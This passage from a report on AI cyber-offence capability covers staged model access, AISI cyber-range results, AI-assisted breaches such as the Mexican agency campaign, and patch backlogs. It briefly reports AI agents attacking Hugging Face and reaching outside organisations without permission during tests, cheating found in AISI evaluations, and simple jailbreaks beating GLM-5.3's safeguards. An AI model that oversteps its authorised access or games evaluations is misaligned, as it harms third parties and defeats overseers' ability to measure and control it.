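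The frontier has not visibly slowed since October. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no human defenders present. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Open-weight developers have kept pace. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier. That figure is for general ability, and the lag in hacking may differ, but three months would give almost any operator little time to prepare.

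### Who gets early access

About 150 organisations is a small share of the world's infrastructure operators and suppliers. *When machines attack* names 14 of the countries that Glasswing added, and none is in Africa or Latin America. An operator outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it gets much less help if its most exposed system is a pump controller from a small manufacturer that is also outside the programme.

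When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few companies with closed models, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai had a commercial reason to say so, but small teams do have less access to these tools. Some may manage without them, because researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, as Axios noted in June.

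Publishing the weights helps those teams and attackers on the same day. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. AISI points out that a developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

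A list could include more small operators if developers used intermediaries. A water industry body, for example, could scan the controllers its members have in common and pass the fixes to all of them. Each company would also be spared hiring people who know how to use the model.

Access lists also don't protect against models that escape control before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about customer access. Lawfare similarly criticizes government reviews that focus on release, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from how companies use models internally. It also doubts that a review with unknown standards and contested legal authority will reliably improve safety.

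### When a government can withdraw access

The June directive showed how quickly a defender can lose a model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A hospital that relied on such a model to sort its security alarms would have had to go back to sorting them by hand.

They consider this a future danger because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, but it grows as models become more useful to defenders. Most countries cannot realistically build a rival model at home. They say that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on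 computers they control, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

The last suggestion conflicts with staging. A strong open-weight model gives a country something to fall back on if it loses access to American models, but releasing that model also ends the buffer. The more often governments withdraw access, the more reason other countries have to support open-weight developers. The South China Morning Post reported that the Fable 5 suspension had created an opening for Chinese companies. A promise not to cut off infrastructure operators in allied countries might therefore preserve the buffer better than a stricter list.

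### Whether defenders use the time

On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter saying that defenders had only "a limited window" to act. Pinsent Masons reports that the signatories asked businesses to treat the work as urgently as a live incident. GLM-5.3's weights came out at about the same time, so the window was already closing for abilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

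Glasswing's members have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. The fixes have to reach users quickly, because attackers can use AI to work out an exploit from a published fix. An attack like the one Epoch AI built on Firefox with GLM-5.3 needs only $1,000 of computing, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

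Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered as much as its supporters claim. Lambert, who favours open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought incidents would have increased, but noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible change.

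A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people in the field call "Black October", then strained the specialists who respond to attacks. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

His comparison has a problem even without Black October, because the largest software companies had already spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to fix flaws when GLM-5.3 came out. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never very great or that the head start worked, and we can't tell which without knowing what would have happened if there had been no Glasswing in April.

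Many operators could have used those months without being on any list. After the December test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre largely repeated the advice in June's Five Eyes statement and told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of it was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An operator that has put off this work for years will probably not do it in an extra five months unless a regulator, an insurer or its own board insists.

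## What tests and real attacks show about AI as an attacker

The risk operators take by putting off basic security work depends on what AI can already do to a working network. Researchers can test the newest models, but mostly on targets they built for the purpose. Most published cases of real attacks by criminals and spies involve older models, and investigators see only part of what the attackers did. The tests and the real attacks both suggest that AI can now do much of the technical work of a break-in. It is less clear whether AI can get past defenders who are watching for an attack, or take control of physical equipment.

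### Short tasks

AISI runs two kinds of cyber test, short tasks and cyber ranges. The short tasks include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

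In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. In a comparison AISI published a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports, so the 2.8-point gap between it and GPT-5.5 probably means little.

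A model that does well on short tasks may still fail at a real attack, which requires completing dozens of them in sequence. If it has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes the whole sequence in only 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes in 19%, and at 98% in 52%. Models can retry failed steps, so actual success rates won't match this calculation exactly, but it helps explain how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does.

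### Two simulated networks

Each of AISI's cyber ranges is a chain of machines, services and vulnerabilities that the model, acting as the attacker, has to work through. The model starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test whether it could break in.

The Last Ones, the 32-step, 20-hour attack on a company network, begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker explores the network, and ends with a complete takeover. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's reports from the spring of 2026 give these results:

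| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | never |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | not given | never |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results in the table aren't enough to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5 reliably, or to prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the older one at The Last Ones. However, two models did complete an attack that no earlier model had finished. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected the models to get further with more.

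In its first tests on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The three later successes show that a model can get through one simulated plant. Real plants use controllers from many manufacturers, and some of those controllers are decades old, so an attack that works at one site may need many changes to work at the next.

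Success counts can also flatter a model. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How fast the ability has grown

AISI uses the short tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, here 80%. Length means how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

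$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes with the longer doubling time and to 94 minutes with the shorter one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day. But even from a horizon twice as long, the trend would have taken 18 months to reach eight hours.

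AISI doesn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it can hardly tell how much further the best models could go. It has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. To keep success rates low enough to measure, it also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple set of tools, so its results understate what the models can do.

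The earlier estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, is more robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI had published no newer figure for cyber tasks by 25 November.

Danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as the time horizon. If an attack takes 20 hours, adding one hour to the horizon may make no difference, but a later doubling may make the whole attack possible.

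### Tests with real software and live defenders

AISI's two ranges have no defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. But a small water company with nobody watching its alarms at night may have more in common with the ranges than with a large bank.

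If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried even a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that stopped the attack, a model's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%.

Newer models may not have become much better at avoiding detection. The security testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 narrow challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94%. At evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

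Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody had planted flaws in these products, so the models often had to find new ones. Astra, the newer model, solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

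| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings did not always match the models' performance. The "elite" label alone is therefore not a good reason to assume that those challenges will resist the models for much longer. However, Irregular has not yet seen a successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's takeover of AISI's hardest simulated network doesn't contradict this, because that network had no human defenders.

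*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against an active AI defender. In each of 20 contests, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked one of two professionally built networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. The defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords, add firewall rules and tighten settings, then watched the logs and tried to block the attacker. Each contest lasted about six hours in total.

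The attackers compromised the company network in all ten contests, taking over two to 12 machines each time. On the military network, they lost or reached a stalemate in all ten. This pattern held whichever model was defending, which suggests that the network's design mattered more than the defender's skill. In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control them. Security software needs deep access to machines, so an intruder who takes it over gets the same access.

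The military result is less reassuring than it looks, because six hours might not have been enough to take over the network even without a defender. In earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over the military network completely, compared with four for the company network. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans well before the contest ended. That is plausible, but a longer contest would be a better test. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security agents. Nobody has yet published an equivalent test against a team of human defenders on a working power or water system.

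### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used commercial AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker compromised thousands of servers and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. Check Point Research, part of a security company, says the breach affected tax records, patient files and electoral systems, among other things.

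The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code to explore the victims' networks, write exploits and carry out commands, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data that came back. The attacker then gave Claude new tasks based on that analysis. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands, about five per prompt. So a person directed the attack throughout, but didn't have to type most of the commands or know how to write the tools. The person also broke into several of the victims' networks by hand.

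The campaign reached a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from this part of the attack, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude did this in hours, while a person working by hand would normally need much longer.

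A single password protected the server's web interface. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

The utility's defence narrowly held. Claude could reach the login page from the office network, and the page required only a password. Stricter separation of the networks would have kept Claude from reaching the page, and with a second login factor, guessing the password would not have been enough to get in. Dragos says AI-assisted attackers rely on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and exposed routes into industrial systems. It recommends the usual remedies, along with monitoring inside the control network in case they fail.

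Dragos saw no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment in this case or in its other investigations. This finding carries some weight because Dragos sells protection for such equipment and has little commercial reason to play down the danger. AI reduced the time and skill the attacker needed. Claude wrote the main attack program, about 17,000 lines long, and kept revising it as parts failed. A separate program for controlling the compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

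### Espionage and the banned accounts

Suspected Chinese state hackers handed most of their work to AI before the Mexican attacker did. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that they had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against 30 targets around the world. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations on its own, according to VentureBeat.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), adds that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The hackers connected Claude to freely available security-testing tools so that it could run them itself and decide what to do next. They used 30 catalogued techniques, and dozens of less dangerous users each used about as many. The hackers differed from those users in having built a system for linking the steps.

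The campaign is one of 832 cases in a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or possible damage.

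Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and almost as many used it to disguise their files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, the skill that the cyber ranges test most heavily. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all 832.

The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are getting more help from AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores also don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic designed them to stay high when a user builds something dangerous, even if there is no known victim.

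A user's skill was a poor predictor of how much they gained from AI. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. This supports Murphy and Stone's worry that AI will relieve the shortage of skilled attackers, at least among the people Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and could not see people who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own computers.

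### How far attacks on infrastructure have got

Gambit Security later documented a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in break-ins at six organisations in late June 2026. The victims included an Australian energy utility and a financial services company, as Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports. At one victim, Claude ranked the databases by importance at the operator's request, then copied data from two servers. The operator stole one of the copies.

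At the energy utility, Claude tried to change the firewall's settings. When its first method failed, it edited the whole configuration and uploaded it, and after that nobody could reach the firewall. An attacker who only wants to steal data might accidentally cause an outage this way.

The known cases that involve infrastructure, health records or finance differ a lot in how far the attacker got.

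| Target | Date | How far the attacker got | Service interrupted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and infrastructure bodies in several countries | 2025 | Intrusion | None described |
| Mexican agencies, including patient files | December 2025 to February 2026 | Intrusion and data theft | None described |
| Monterrey water utility | From January 2026 | Intrusion into the office network, failed attempt on the control systems | None described |
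| Australian energy utility | June 2026 | Intrusion | Firewall unreachable, no loss of energy supply described |
| Financial services company | June 2026 | Intrusion | None described |

AI has therefore helped attackers get into organisations that provide essential services, but none of these accounts describes customers losing power, water, treatment or payments because of it. Moving from the office network to the equipment still seems difficult. There are too few cases to say whether attackers stopped short of disrupting services because the defences were good, because they wanted something else, or because the models were not yet good enough.

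Other attackers are collecting the kind of initial access that AISI gives models at the start of its range tests. An operation called Zerofot used an AI-written scanner to search the internet for passwords and access keys that people had exposed by mistake. In seven weeks it gathered 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines. These give an attacker many places to start without needing a zero-day.

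AI agents under test also reached outside organisations without permission in 2026, in incidents that AISI and several AI companies disclosed.

### Why incident counts mislead

Attackers don't report which tools they used, and a victim's logs may not show whether a person or a model typed a command. Check Point notes that in Mexico, researchers learned what AI had done only after they recovered files from the attacker's servers. If the attacker had been more careful, the break-in might have looked ordinary. Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented in the known cases. Some AI-written tools also make discovery easier because they leave labels that describe the attack.

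The number of publicly known break-ins involving AI depends on how often investigators recognise its use, as well as how often attackers use it. Suppose attackers use AI in 100 break-ins every year. If investigators improve from recognising it in 5% of them one year to 15% the next, the public count rises from five to 15. The count could also fall while attacks increase, if attackers switch to models they run themselves, where no AI company can see their requests.

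The reported size of a breach can change even when the breach is well documented. In March, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reported that one breach had affected ten agencies and a financial institution. Later accounts settled on nine agencies.

Companies also count different things. Anthropic's study counts accounts. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* tracks malware that contacts an AI model while it runs, including a program that Russian state hackers used to steal documents in Ukraine. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", a figure that AHEAD repeats. That figure could include attacks in which those adversaries didn't use AI. Adding these numbers would make no sense, and an increase in one doesn't confirm an increase in another. Anthropic, Google Cloud and CrowdStrike all sell security products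 or AI models, so they benefit from attention to the subject.

AI also makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Balassone and colleagues told their attacking agents to imitate five known state-backed groups. In the contests the attackers won, 55% to 80% of the techniques matched the public profile of the group being imitated. A ransomware gang could do the same, and investigators who identify attackers by their usual techniques might then attribute its attack to a foreign government.

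The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence that there won't be one. If major disruptions happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Attackers have been able to download a model close to Mythos Preview only since the end of August. If major disruptions happened once a year on average, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in the three months to the end of November. At four a year, the chance would be 37%. Three months without a major disruption would therefore be evidence against weekly disasters, but not enough to tell a safe world from one with a serious attack every year.

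Attackers also take time to adopt new models. The ransomware operator was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the Mexican attacker relied partly on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The real attacks therefore mostly show what people could do with weaker models than those that completed the ranges.

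## Whether flaws can be fixed before they are exploited

An attacker can't exploit a flaw on a machine that already has the fix, however capable the attacker's AI model is. Several steps separate finding a flaw from installing its fix, and different people are responsible for each. AI has made some of these steps much faster and has barely changed others.

### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library of encryption code that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in it. The model also wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves its identity. A fake bank site could then have looked genuine to customers. The flaw is now in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-5194, and wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed it.

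A flaw like this one goes through seven steps.

| Step | Who does it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with the code and a good model | Much faster |
| Checking | Security specialists, who reproduce the flaw and rate its severity | Somewhat faster, but people still decide |
| Report | The finder, in private | Little, except that there are many more reports |
| Patch writing | The supplier or volunteer maintainers | Faster where a company fixes its own code |
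| Release | The supplier, then every manufacturer that built the code into a product | Little |
| Testing | The operator | Little so far |
| Installation | The operator, on every affected machine | Little so far |

The discovery of flaws has changed most. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

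When Anthropic finds a flaw in open-source software, it usually passes it to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only patched bugs, which were 75 of the 530 reported at the time, so the typical wait is probably much longer. Companies can work faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

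Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* divides the company's process into discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure. The operator's work starts after disclosure, when the supplier may regard its own as largely finished. Fixes to a library such as wolfSSL take longer to reach operators because manufacturers must first put the corrected code into their own products, as they did after Heartbleed.

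### How a patch helps attackers

Anyone who has both the old and patched versions of a program can compare them to see what changed. Suppose the new version refuses any name longer than 32 characters. An attacker can guess that a longer name makes the old version write past the memory reserved for the name, and can concentrate on turning that flaw into an exploit.

Attackers have worked backwards from patches to exploit the flaws they fix for years, but it used to take skill and time. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that current models can turn a patch into a working exploit in well under a day. The board worries about "unpatchable time windows", in which an operator would have to test and install a patch on a critical system faster than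 an attacker can turn it into an exploit.

Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready also protects users less when many people are searching with similar models. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Presumably somebody else had found those flaws or the maintainers had removed them by accident, and an attacker could have found them too.

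### Time to exploit and time to patch

The two best-known annual reports on computer break-ins suggest that defenders were falling behind before Mythos Preview appeared. One is from Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates attacks for clients, and the other is from the telecoms company Verizon, which combines data from many contributors. Both companies sell security services, as does Qualys, which supplied Verizon's patching figures.

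| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit (Google) | 63 days | −1 day | −7 days |
| Median time to patch a known exploited flaw fully (Verizon) | not given | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | not given | 38% | 26% |
| Known exploited flaws facing the median organisation (Verizon) | not given | 11 | 16 |

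The figures in the first row come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and those in the other rows from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Google counts from the release of the patch, so −7 days means attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

It would be easy to conclude from that number that patching is now pointless, but a few very early attacks can pull a mean down a long way. If attackers exploit eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it, the mean is

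$$\frac{8 \times 10 + 2 \times (-75)}{10} = -7 \text{ days},$$

even though a prompt operator would have been safe from eight of the ten. The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and leaves out the many that nobody did.

Patching still matters after a zero-day attack, because more attackers usually follow. For example, Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patch came out, and three more did so afterward.

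Neither Mandiant nor Verizon blames AI for most of this. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its own report, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers think attackers are exploiting more flaws mainly because organisations can't keep up with patching, though they expect new AI models to make this worse. Verizon's data run only from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

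A rough calculation supports the idea that organisations can do only about the same amount of patching each year, even as the number of flaws grows. In 2024 the median organisation faced 11 known exploited flaws, and organisations fully fixed 38% of such flaws, or about 4.2 each. In 2025 the median rose to 16 and the share fell to 26%, which also gives about 4.2. Multiplying a median by an overall share isn't rigorous.

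Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys drew on more than a billion anonymised patching records, but these come only from organisations that Qualys could observe. A small utility that doesn't track its flaws may well be slower to fix them.

### Counting critical flaws

The public catalogue gives an idea of how many new flaws need fixing. Each CVE can receive a severity score of up to 10, with higher scores for flaws that are easy to exploit, require no special access and could do great damage. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical CVEs, which score nine or more.

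| Period | Critical CVEs per day |
|---|---|
| 2018–21 | about 7 |
| 2022–25 | 10 |
| 1 April to 18 May 2026 | almost 20 |

The last period is only seven weeks long. Aldasoro and colleagues think the jump may be linked to Mythos Preview and other new models, but warn that the count also depends on how much software there is and how many researchers are looking for flaws. The count can also rise when suppliers change how they report flaws, as Mozilla did when it began giving each memory flaw its own CVE.

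Anthropic's scans of open-source software can explain only a small part of the increase. Ten extra critical CVEs a day for 48 days makes 480. By 22 May, the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had received only 88 public identifiers, across all levels of severity, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Most of what Anthropic had found by then was still secret and would reach the catalogue later, if at all. Suppliers that scanned their own code may account for more of the rise.

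### What became of Glasswing's findings

Anthropic's May update didn't say how many of their 10,000-plus flaws Glasswing's partners had fixed. The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
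| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unchecked findings | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | unknown |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the findings directly, without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. The security firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 were reported through them. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but many are real flaws that nobody has had time to report, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

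Patching is slower still. In May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. By November they had fixed 629, or 12% of those reported by then, but the number still waiting had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic could reasonably say in May that most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, but that no longer explains the gap. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still be open after more than five months.

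Maintainers don't seem to be speeding up either. Garrity's check used a late-August dashboard total of 421 patched flaws, which implies that maintainers fixed about 3.4 a day between May and August and about 3.1 a day from then until November. At that pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take almost four years.

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. Some of the unchecked reports will be wrong, and others won't be urgent. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

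Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the company's detailed ledger showed 202. Anthropic has since corrected some totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of flaws reported fell between October and November because many had been duplicates.

The last row of the table matters most to an operator, but nobody can fill it in. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it.

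### The people who maintain free software

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that companies build into their products, and they can't hire more staff when reports of flaws pile up. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor reports that other people had generated with AI.

Even a good report takes a maintainer time to handle. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Garrity's summary of Stenberg's account, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings from one project are too few to judge the model's overall accuracy, and the outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. But the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers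 already know about it or see no reason to fix it, and volunteers still have to deal with those reports.

*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, says that backlogs forced some projects, including curl, to close programmes that paid people for reporting flaws. These programmes made sense when flaws were hard to find, but became difficult to sustain once anyone could produce a plausible report in minutes.

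Anthropic is paying for some help through the Open Source Security Foundation, which assists maintainers in sorting reports. It would probably help more if finders sent a tested patch with each report. The maintainer would still have to read the patch and take responsibility for it, but wouldn't have to write it.

### A queue that grows

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the number of critical CVEs doubles from 10 to 20 a day and that 5% of them concern one particular operator. In a 30-day month its load goes from 15 flaws to 30. If its staff can fix 20 a month, they used to have time to spare, but now

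$$\text{backlog after } t \text{ months} = (30 - 20) \times t,$$

which comes to 10 flaws after a month and 120 after a year. If the staff work through the flaws in order of arrival, a flaw disclosed at the end of that year waits six months. The staff haven't become any slower, and a doubling of the load has turned a comfortable position into one that gets worse every month.

The result changes a lot if defenders first fix the flaws that attackers are using. The table shows the backlog after a year if attackers exploit 10% or 80% of the flaws.

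| Order of work | Share exploited | Flaws in the backlog | Exploited flaws in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10% | 120 | 12 |
| Exploited flaws first | 10% | 120 | 0 |
| Order of arrival | 80% | 120 | 96 |
| Exploited flaws first | 80% | 120 | 48 |

If attackers exploit 10% of flaws, only three new ones a month are urgent, and the operator can easily fix those. The backlog is just as long, but none of the flaws in it are known to be exploited. Fixing urgent flaws first works until attackers exploit more than two-thirds of new flaws, because there are then more urgent ones than the 20 a month that staff can fix.

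Attackers seem to exploit a small share of flaws today. The median organisation in Verizon's data faced only 16 known exploited flaws in 2025. AI could raise that share by making exploits easier to write, since an attacker with a good model no longer has to choose which few flaws are worth the effort.

Ranking flaws has other weaknesses. Operators learn that attackers are using a flaw only after an attack, so the first victims get no warning. The European Systemic Risk Board says attackers can also combine several minor flaws, each of which a bank had sensibly put off fixing. Judging each flaw also takes time. If 30 new flaws arrive each month and sorting them takes as long as fixing three, staff who could have fixed 20 can fix only 17, and the backlog grows by 13 a month.

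The example also treats every flaw as a separate job. One update can remove dozens of flaws, so twice as many CVEs may mean much less than twice the work. But a single flaw may affect hundreds of machines. Ranking flaws helps staff decide where to start, but they still have to patch every affected machine. This is probably one reason why organisations fully fixed only a quarter of the known exploited flaws, even though the list was short. According to CISO Platform, a site for security managers, 60–70% of such flaws are still open after a week even in well-run organisations, if each affected machine is counted separately.

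### The patch wave

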